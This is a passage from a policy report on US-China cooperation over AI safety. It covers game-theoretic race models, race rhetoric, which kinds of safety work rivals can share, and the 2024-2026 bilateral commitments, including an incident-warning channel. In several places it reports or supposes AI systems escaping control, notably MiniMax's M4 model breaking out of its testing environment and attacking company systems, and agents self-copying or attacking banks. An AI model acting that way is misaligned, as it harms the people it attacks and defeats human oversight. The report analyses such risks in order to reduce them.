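where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. A state with a k of zero would care only about its own gain. Grieco thought that k was always above zero, and that it was higher between old enemies than between allies.

Suppose a joint research project would be worth 2 to the United States and 4 to China, and each country puts weight k on the difference between its own gain and the other's. The United States then values the project at 2 − k(4 − 2), or 2 − 2k, so it refuses if k is greater than 1, even though it would have gained 2. China values the same project at 4 + 2k, because it counts its larger gain as an additional benefit.

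Now suppose an agreement would prevent an accident that would lower each country's payoff by 3. The gap is zero, so k times the gap is also zero, and the agreement is worth 3 to each country however much they distrust each other.

| Sensitivity to the gap (k) | Value of gaining 2 while the rival gains 4 | Value of each side avoiding a loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
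| 2 | −2 | 3 |
| 5 | −8 | 3 |

More generally, a state accepts a deal if its rival's gain is less than 1 + 1/k times its own. When k is 1, the rival can gain almost twice as much as the state does, and when k is 4, it can gain almost a quarter more. Compensation can sometimes make an unequal deal acceptable. If China gave the United States 1 unit of its gain from the research project, each would gain 3 and the United States would accept at any k.

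Avoided losses are rarely equal. If an agreement saved the United States 6 and China 5, China would accept it only if China's k was below 5. The formula also assumes that a state gives some weight to its own gain. A state that cared only about the gap would see no value in an equal avoided loss, and a contest between two such states would be zero-sum.

In 1991 the political scientists Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell each argued that relative gains matter less than Grieco's followers supposed. Snidal pointed out that most states have several rivals. If two states reject a profitable deal because one would gain slightly more, both fall behind everyone else. This argument is weaker for AI, because the United States and China are so far ahead that each worries mostly about the other. A researcher also argued, in a project summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, that Snidal's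 conclusions fail for public goods, which benefit even those who did nothing to provide them. Fewer AI accidents would be a public good, since countries such as India and France would be safer too.

Powell argued that a state should care about a gap in gains because its rival might turn the larger gain into military strength and use it. If war would do both sides too much harm, a state can let its rival gain more. The American and Chinese nuclear arsenals would make war extremely destructive, which should help cooperation. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences good enough to neutralise a nuclear deterrent. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods. On Powell's reasoning,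 a government that shares these fears will object more to its rival's gains than one that agrees with Fearon.

### What racing does to safety

If two governments refuse to cooperate, they may end up in the kind of race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman first modelled in 2013. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

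A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, all n teams settle on the same level of safety:

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Greater enmity and more teams therefore both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when everyone knows everything. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

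| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of the danger from real AI. But they show why bitter rivals could gain from an agreement. In the first row, two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster. Without information, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Each wins half the time, and the winner's AI works half the time, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety instead, each would still win half the time, but the winner's AI would always work, so each team's expected payoff would rise to 0.50.

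Both teams would want an agreement, but it would be hard to keep because each could gain by breaking it. If one team secretly lowered its safety to about 0.82 while the other kept its promise, the cheating team would win two-thirds of the time. Its expected payoff would be 0.54, while the honest team's would fall to 0.33. The model also only covers enmity up to 1. Teams with greater enmity would prefer a disaster to the other's victory, so they might not even share an interest in preventing disaster.

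*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins. Its model includes "decisiveness", which sets how much a small lead matters. A team with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 99% of the time when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is more likely to win the race.

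Emery-Xu and his co-authors also reached a more hopeful result, that openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy except when a small lead is nearly certain to bring victory. Two states that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close together and cut safety drastically to win, but the first effect usually matters more. They cite the atomic bomb, where uncertainty about Germany's progress made American leaders more willing to put speed before safety. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

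*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related analysis, finds that a trailing state waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology when the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. The worrying case is a capable follower in a bitter rivalry, which could describe China and the United States.

A bargain might prevent such a race. *The IAEA Solution* describes one in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they don't divert material to weapons. The pact can hold without outside enforcement if each side would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small.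 Nobody has shown whether the current American lead of some months is in that range.

### Does talk of a race help to start one?

These models assume that a race already exists, but politicians and companies may help to create one by talking about it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the dangers of race rhetoric separately from those of an actual race. If American officials say they must beat China to a decisive technology, Chinese officials have reason to hurry, and their hurry then seems to prove the Americans right. The paper warns of less care over safety and a greater risk of conflict. It also acknowledges that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitions for global leadership.

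The Cold War offers a precedent. American politicians in the late 1950s warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Rendall and his co-authors think something similar could happen with AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. China does not yet seem to them intent on racing to superintelligence, so they think the United States could provoke the race it fears. But a government's intentions are hard to observe, and Chinese companies are competing intensely to build better models.

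People also use talk of a race to resist regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such talk weakens domestic rules and reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" by arguing that America should beat China through innovation and not burden developers with European-style rules. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, says, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

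An essay from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that calling AI development a race makes speed the priority and makes it politically sensitive to share safety information. That may well be true, but the argument also suits the Chinese government, which would like the United States to stop treating AI as a reason for export controls.

Few researchers have tested whether such language changes anyone's mind. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a survey experiment with American adults, published in January 2019. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

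- The first quoted a national security official and said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead.
- The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

The researchers asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27%. None of the articles changed support for cooperation much. Musk's and Hawking's warnings were both about war, so it is odd that only Musk's had a clear effect, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

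The experiment also can't show whether race language creates support for racing, because every respondent read that a race was beginning. Its more useful finding may be that they did not see the two policies as opposites. On average, they weakly supported both, and their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated.

A smaller experiment, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked 42 members of an online group to estimate how likely the United States and China were to take four cooperative steps. About half first imagined being the American president and hearing of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Imagining this crisis may have made cooperation seem more likely, but the sample, drawn from one online group, is far too small to settle the matter.

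Recent polls also find that most Americans consider US leadership in AI crucial (RAND, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*), but that most voters prefer stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Change Research, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, April 2026). Neither the US nor the Chinese government faces much public demand for international rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Chinese respondents preferred national regulation of AI to international regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation.

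### What the two countries could gain

Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* calls safety one of the few areas where the two countries can still cooperate meaningfully. One reason is that a country can't protect itself alone from accidents that begin elsewhere. When MiniMax's M4 model escaped from its testing environment in 2026, it attacked the company's own systems. A similar model could attack a bank in New York, and an American model could attack one in Shanghai. Each government would benefit if the other's companies tested their models more carefully.

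Both governments also have enemies in common. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the United States and China agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency despite poor relations. Criminals and terrorists with capable AI models could threaten both countries in the same way. A warning that a gang had stolen a model's weights would help the recipient without weakening the sender.

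The country that is ahead sometimes benefits from giving safety technology to its rival. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, so Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had these devices too. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An American lab that found a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying themselves without permission might have the same reason to share it with Chinese labs.

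Talks can be useful even without an agreement, because each side learns what the other fears and what it means by familiar words. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, can mean safety or security. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) found that a Chinese government-linked institute tested models for knowledge of hazardous chemicals under "content security", a category that also included gambling and pornography. For hazardous chemicals, American documents focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon. An American official who heard that a Chinese model had passed its safety tests could easily misunderstand what the tests covered.

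Misunderstandings are most dangerous in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could each expect to win a war. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already compromised its computer systems. An attack by an AI agent acting without permission might be impossible to tell apart from a deliberate one. If the agent's country of origin could quickly explain what had happened and help stop the agent, the victim would have less reason to retaliate.

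### What can rivals share safely?

Safety research can make AI more capable as well as safer, so cooperation could help a rival catch up. Bucknall and his co-authors, who included researchers from Oxford, RAND and Carnegie, judged possible areas of work by four risks:

- It could advance the most capable AI anywhere in the world.
- It could help the rival's AI more than one's own.
- It could expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
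- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They applied these criteria to four areas. Verification means ways to check claims about an AI system or data centre. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a standard definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of what models can do.

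| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

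Protocols are the best candidates for cooperation because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Two countries can agree on when to report an accident without telling each other how they train their models. They could also agree on standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own security measures secret. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often try to write standards that favour themselves.

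Sharing evaluations is riskier because testers have to draw out a model's full abilities, and a country that shared its best methods for doing so could teach its rival how to improve a model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers then built the technique into their products. Tests for help with biological weapons or hacking might also reveal what the testers know about those subjects. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk.

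The researchers based these grades on judgement and did not observe or measure leaks. They also considered only each topic's risks, not its benefits. A harmless topic could therefore be useless, and joint testing could be worth some risk.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and their co-authors looked instead for topics the two countries already agreed on. They collected 44 documents from governments, companies and legal experts, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and compared 430 passages. They rated agreement as strong if most of the material matched, moderate if there were important differences, and weak if most of it expressed different views.

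Agreement was strong on making AI reliable, telling users how a system works, using AI to improve safety, and consulting companies, academics and others. It was moderate on model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, watermarking and licensing, and on concerns about dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity. It was weak on privacy, legal liability and disclosure of information.

The documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and many of the American passages come from a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked. Chinese views have changed too. The study found much less concern in China than in America about AI's ability to persuade people and about systems that evade human control, but in December 2026 DeepSeek named harmful manipulation and loss of control among the four main risks in its new policy. One company doesn't speak for the government, but the study's ratings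 may understate how much the two countries now agree on these points.

The two studies partly conflict over evaluations. Siddiqui et al. want the governments to discuss tests for capabilities that matter to national security, but Bucknall et al. consider such tests among the more sensitive topics. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on which dangers to test for and which results should stop a release, while each keeps its own test questions and methods secret. Incident standards seem even easier to agree on, because they reveal little and the two countries could begin with a shared definition of an incident.

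### Could either side trust the other?

A promise that nobody can check may be worth little, as the cheating team in the race model shows. Software is harder to check than missile silos, which satellites can photograph, because it can sit on any computer. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional arms control a poor fit for artificial general intelligence. Its alternatives include an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. In June, Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement to control AI arms (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026).

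Inspections could help, but inspectors with enough access to catch cheating might also learn secrets, such as what hardware a company uses in its data centre and how to attack it. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting countries fly over one another's territory with sensors that everyone had approved and that had limited resolution. Researchers are developing ways to check how much computing a developer has used without revealing anything else. These methods are immature, and the amount of computing used is becoming a poor guide to a model's ability.

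An agreement to slow AI development would therefore be hard to enforce today, but smaller arrangements may not need enforcement. The United States did not have to inspect Soviet weapons before sharing its safety devices, because Soviet officers had their own reasons to use them. A company that receives a warning about stolen weights also has good reason to act on it. These measures can make accidents less likely, but they would not stop a race.

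Americans who distrust China's motives fear that it would use talks to obtain better chips or more time to catch up. Grieco's formula shows how such a concession could turn a good deal into a bad one. Suppose an arrangement to report incidents is worth 2 to each country, which both would accept at any k. If China also insists on chips that add 3 to its gain and subtract 1 from that of the United States, the gains become 1 for the United States and 5 for China. The United States should then refuse if its k is above 0.25. It could avoid this by keeping chips out of the talks, and the two countries can warn each other about accidents while export controls remain in place.

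The worry about losing time is weak when companies can keep working while officials talk, but stronger when the proposal is a pause, since a lead of a few months could disappear during long negotiations. China also has reason to be suspicious of a pause, because one that left American companies permanently ahead would suit the United States.

Know-how could also leak through personal contact, whatever the official topic. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and Bucknall and his co-authors describe such ventures as a significant boost to China's technology industry. But in 2015 a team there invented deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI everywhere. The laboratory did general AI research, so it is a better guide to the risks of broad collaboration than to the risks of a meeting about incident reports. Governments can reduce the risk by limiting the topics and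 choosing who attends, but they can't eliminate it.

A crisis line is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary. After an AI incident, the victim might take silence as a sign of guilt, which could make the situation worse. A government that did answer might lie, or might not yet know what its own companies' systems had done.

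Preparation would help with some of this. Operators of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour to check that the equipment worked and someone was there. For AI, the US and China could agree in advance who would answer and what technical evidence they would send. Engineers might be able to talk when ministers would not, for example to identify and block a runaway program. Neither government could force the other to reply, so each would still need its own defences.

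## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI?

The American and Chinese governments have twice published commitments about AI. In November 2024 they said that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has since described a broader understanding about military decisions, but neither government has included it in a written statement.

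### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva for those talks on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

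The Americans wanted to compare views on the dangers of AI, and complained about its misuse, including by China. They had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their restrictions on technology exports. The Chinese objected to those restrictions and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI rules. Both governments called the discussion constructive but issued no joint statement. Later that summer officials spoke of a second round, but it did not take place before Biden left office.

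### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Each government published an account affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Newspapers had predicted such a pledge before the San Francisco meeting a year earlier, but the presidents did not make one then.

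The United States gave up little in Lima because it had already promised, in a 2022 review of its nuclear policy, to keep a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made similar promises, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to join them. China mainly wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not get that promise.

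The Lima statement covers less than the American policy because it mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep to it and still let AI analyse radar and satellite data and tell its leaders that an attack had begun. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. An officer who trusted an AI system too much might have passed the warning on. If a leader had then ordered retaliation, a human would still have made the decision.

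### From Lima to Beijing

The next formal talks on AI came more than two years after the Geneva talks. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and was soon in a trade war with China. He and Xi met in South Korea that October to ease it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) listed Chinese commitments on the ingredients of fentanyl, on rare earths and on American chipmakers. According to China's account, Xi named AI as one of several promising areas for cooperation, but no formal dialogue followed for almost a year.

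Relations were still poor when Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), the United States had just sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. In a memo, the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Two days before Trump landed, federal prosecutors unsealed charges against the mayor of a California city for acting as an illegal Chinese agent.

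The visit went ahead anyway, and according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Trump would receive Xi in Washington in the autumn. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Xi wanted to extend the trade-war truce and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the summit had moved government talks on AI into "a more pragmatic framework". The practical arrangements came four months later.

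### Washington, September 2026

Officials prepared the AI agreement alongside their tariff negotiations. Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York shortly before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. Their teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported an American proposal that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

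China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already discussed it in Geneva. The ministry may have meant the first under the new arrangement. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks, whereas Bessent and He, who are now in charge, also negotiate over tariffs. That could tempt either government to trade AI safety for something else, and Roytburg listed looser chip controls among Xi's main requests that week. There is no public sign that Xi got them in return for the agreement on AI, and the United States tightened the controls just before the presidents next met.

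In public, Trump sounded much less interested in an agreement than Bessent did. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the 24th he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later Xi stood next to him and said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

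Both governments had at first been suspicious of those warnings. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump had dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China win the race, and Chinese leaders and state-backed media had accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "fearmongering" meant to help the United States win it.

The White House published the results late on 25 September, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews quotes both passages on AI. The passages are so alike that officials probably negotiated the wording together, but they are not identical.

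| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents |

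"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced that both sides had agreed to use the term. Chinese officials still used "AI", as did Xinhua, the state news agency, in its four-paragraph announcement, *Urgent* (2026).

The difference could cause trouble, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If an ordinary coding agent from one country broke into a bank in the other, the break-in would be an "SI incident" under the White House's usage. But an official who wanted to avoid reporting it could claim that the agent was not superintelligent, an excuse the Chinese wording does not allow.

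Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but reported that analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

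### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November Bessent said the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

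By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that the exchange had taken place. Officials may have held it privately, or the two governments may count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, since He Lifeng attended and Bessent travelled there with Trump. If so, a dialogue meant to compare testing methods has so far produced nothing that outsiders can examine.

There is no public sign that the incident channel is working either. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Some commentators have likened it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, with an annex that specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the teleprinters at each end. The line was running by 30 August, 71 days later. By 5 December 2026, the same number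 of days had passed since the White House announced the AI channel.

The AI channel may be harder to set up than the hotline in one respect. The hotline's designers only had to make sure messages arrived, because the leaders could decide for themselves when to send them. But an AI company may be the first to know that its model has escaped or been stolen, so each government also has to arrange for companies to tell it quickly, and decide which reports to pass on.

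### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting that year's APEC summit. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" and said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it. He did not define superintelligence or give details of the guardrails, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are consistent if he wants a few rules between the two strongest countries and none from a larger body.

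In China's account, a Chinese-language Xinhua report, Xi called for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI's *anquan* (safety or security) risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua paraphrased Trump as wanting more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", which is Trump's term; it used the ordinary Chinese word for AI when paraphrasing Xi. The two sides also agreed to write an action plan for the overall relationship. The account does not mention guardrails, the AI dialogue, the incident channel or military decisions.

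Bessent is the source for the military understanding, which he described in a television interview on 20 November after returning from China. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, includes all three statements.

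These versions would have different consequences. Some warships can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor might be too slow. A rule about "any military decisions" could forbid this, while a rule about major operations probably would not. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe a commander who approves every target or one who only switched the system on. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

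Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but he runs the Treasury, not the armed forces, and the Chinese account leaves unclear whether Xi believes he made a promise. The Lima statement is narrower but much better documented, because both governments published it.

### Talks outside government

Scholars, scientists and former officials discussed these subjects for years before the governments did. Unofficial dialogues, also called Track 2, let participants try out ideas without committing their countries to anything. The Brookings Institution and a research centre at Tsinghua University began one on AI and security in 2019. In 2020 two of its leading participants, the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, published a joint article urging their countries to work together to reduce the risks of military AI.

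The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, bring together prominent computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Tsinghua's Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Others ruled out systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or that carry out serious cyberattacks by themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese counterparts for similar talks in Geneva twice in 2023, with the knowledge of both governments.

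It is hard to show that any of this changed official policy. One possible case is an article that Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published in October 2023, three months after Kissinger met Xi in Beijing. It urged Biden and Xi to discuss limits on AI when they met in San Francisco. The presidents agreed there to hold the talks that became the Geneva meeting. But officials were already preparing the summit, and the article may have described their plans as much as influenced them. The Lima statement need not have come from scholars either, since American officials had been promoting their own version of it.

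Unofficial groups may be more useful for working out details the presidents have skipped, such as what counts as an AI incident. Experts met at Brookings two weeks after the Washington summit to discuss practical steps for the new dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

### What the agreements amount to

Four questions help to distinguish an agreement from a friendly conversation: did both governments publish it, can either check that the other is complying, are any promised talks or channels operating, and has anyone behaved differently as a result?

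| Commitment | Published by both? | Way to check? | Running? | Known change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | Yes | None | No talks or channel promised | None; it matched existing US policy |
| AI dialogue (2026) | Yes | None announced | Talks in New York in September; no later exchange announced | None |
| Incident channel (2026) | Yes | None announced | No public sign | None |
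| Humans in military decisions (2026) | No | None | No talks or channel promised | None |

The last column is the least certain, because either country would keep secret any change in how it commands its nuclear forces. China may have decided against some use of AI because of what Xi said in Lima, and outsiders would not know. For the same reason, neither government can be sure that the other has kept its word, and neither is likely to let a rival inspect its nuclear command system.

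The incident channel requires less trust than the military promises do. The two governments could show that it works by exchanging a test message and announcing the exchange, without revealing anything about their models. They could also rehearse with a recent case, such as the escape of MiniMax's M4 model. Chinese officials could reasonably have considered that a domestic matter, but if M4 had reached a server abroad, they would have needed to know whom to call. Trump and Xi could settle some of this at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are due to meet again in mid-December.

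### Did rivalry get in the way?

Rivalry has blocked some cooperation between China and the United States, but not all of it. In July 2024, China suspended consultations on nuclear arms control that might have led to detailed limits, because Washington was selling weapons to Taiwan. Only four months later, while the dispute over Taiwan continued, Xi agreed to the one-sentence joint statement on nuclear weapons and AI.

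The record for 2026 fits even less well with the claim that hostility is enough to prevent talks. Trump and Xi met in May despite sanctions and accusations of theft. They announced the incident channel in the same month that three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of building their models on distillation. They met again in Shenzhen on the day a new American chip rule took effect.

The reasons formal AI talks lapsed between Geneva and New York are less clear. The change of president and the trade war probably both contributed. Trump also dislikes international regulation, and might have refused it even if China had no AI industry. But he gives the race as a reason too. According to The Straits Times, he said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

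Rivalry has more clearly affected what the two governments will discuss. The Americans excluded export controls from the Geneva talks. None of the published commitments would slow the development of a model, delay its release or let one country inspect the other's work. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). In his November interview, Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", but also argued that American labs needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

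But rivalry is part of the reason the two governments talked about the subjects they did. The United States does not need a special channel to ask Britain whether an attack by a British AI agent was deliberate, because it would not suspect Britain of starting a war. Bessent said the dialogue with China was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The promise about nuclear weapons likewise matters most between countries that point them at each other. The accidents of the past year gave both governments another reason to talk, which friendly countries would share.

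## What have multilateral meetings on AI achieved?

Since 2023, the United States and China have both accepted several voluntary joint texts at AI summits and the United Nations, alongside dozens of other countries. Since Donald Trump returned to office, the United States has refused some texts that China accepted. In July 2026 China founded an international AI organisation that the United States has not joined.

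| Text or decision | Main subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Dangers of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | Safe AI for development | Proposed it | Co-sponsored it |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign |
| UN resolution, July 2024 | Helping poorer countries build AI skills and capacity | Supported it | Proposed it |
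| Paris statement, February 2025 | Access, sustainability, international governance | Did not sign | Signed |
| UN resolution, August 2025 | Creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | No vote held | No vote held |
| UN vote, February 2026 | Appointing the panel's members | Against | In favour |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Access, skills and adoption | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Standards and help for developing countries | Not a member | Founding member |

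Only the last of these rests on a treaty that countries ratify.

### From catastrophe to access

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, but left each country to make its own policies. The summit also led to the series of international scientific reports that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

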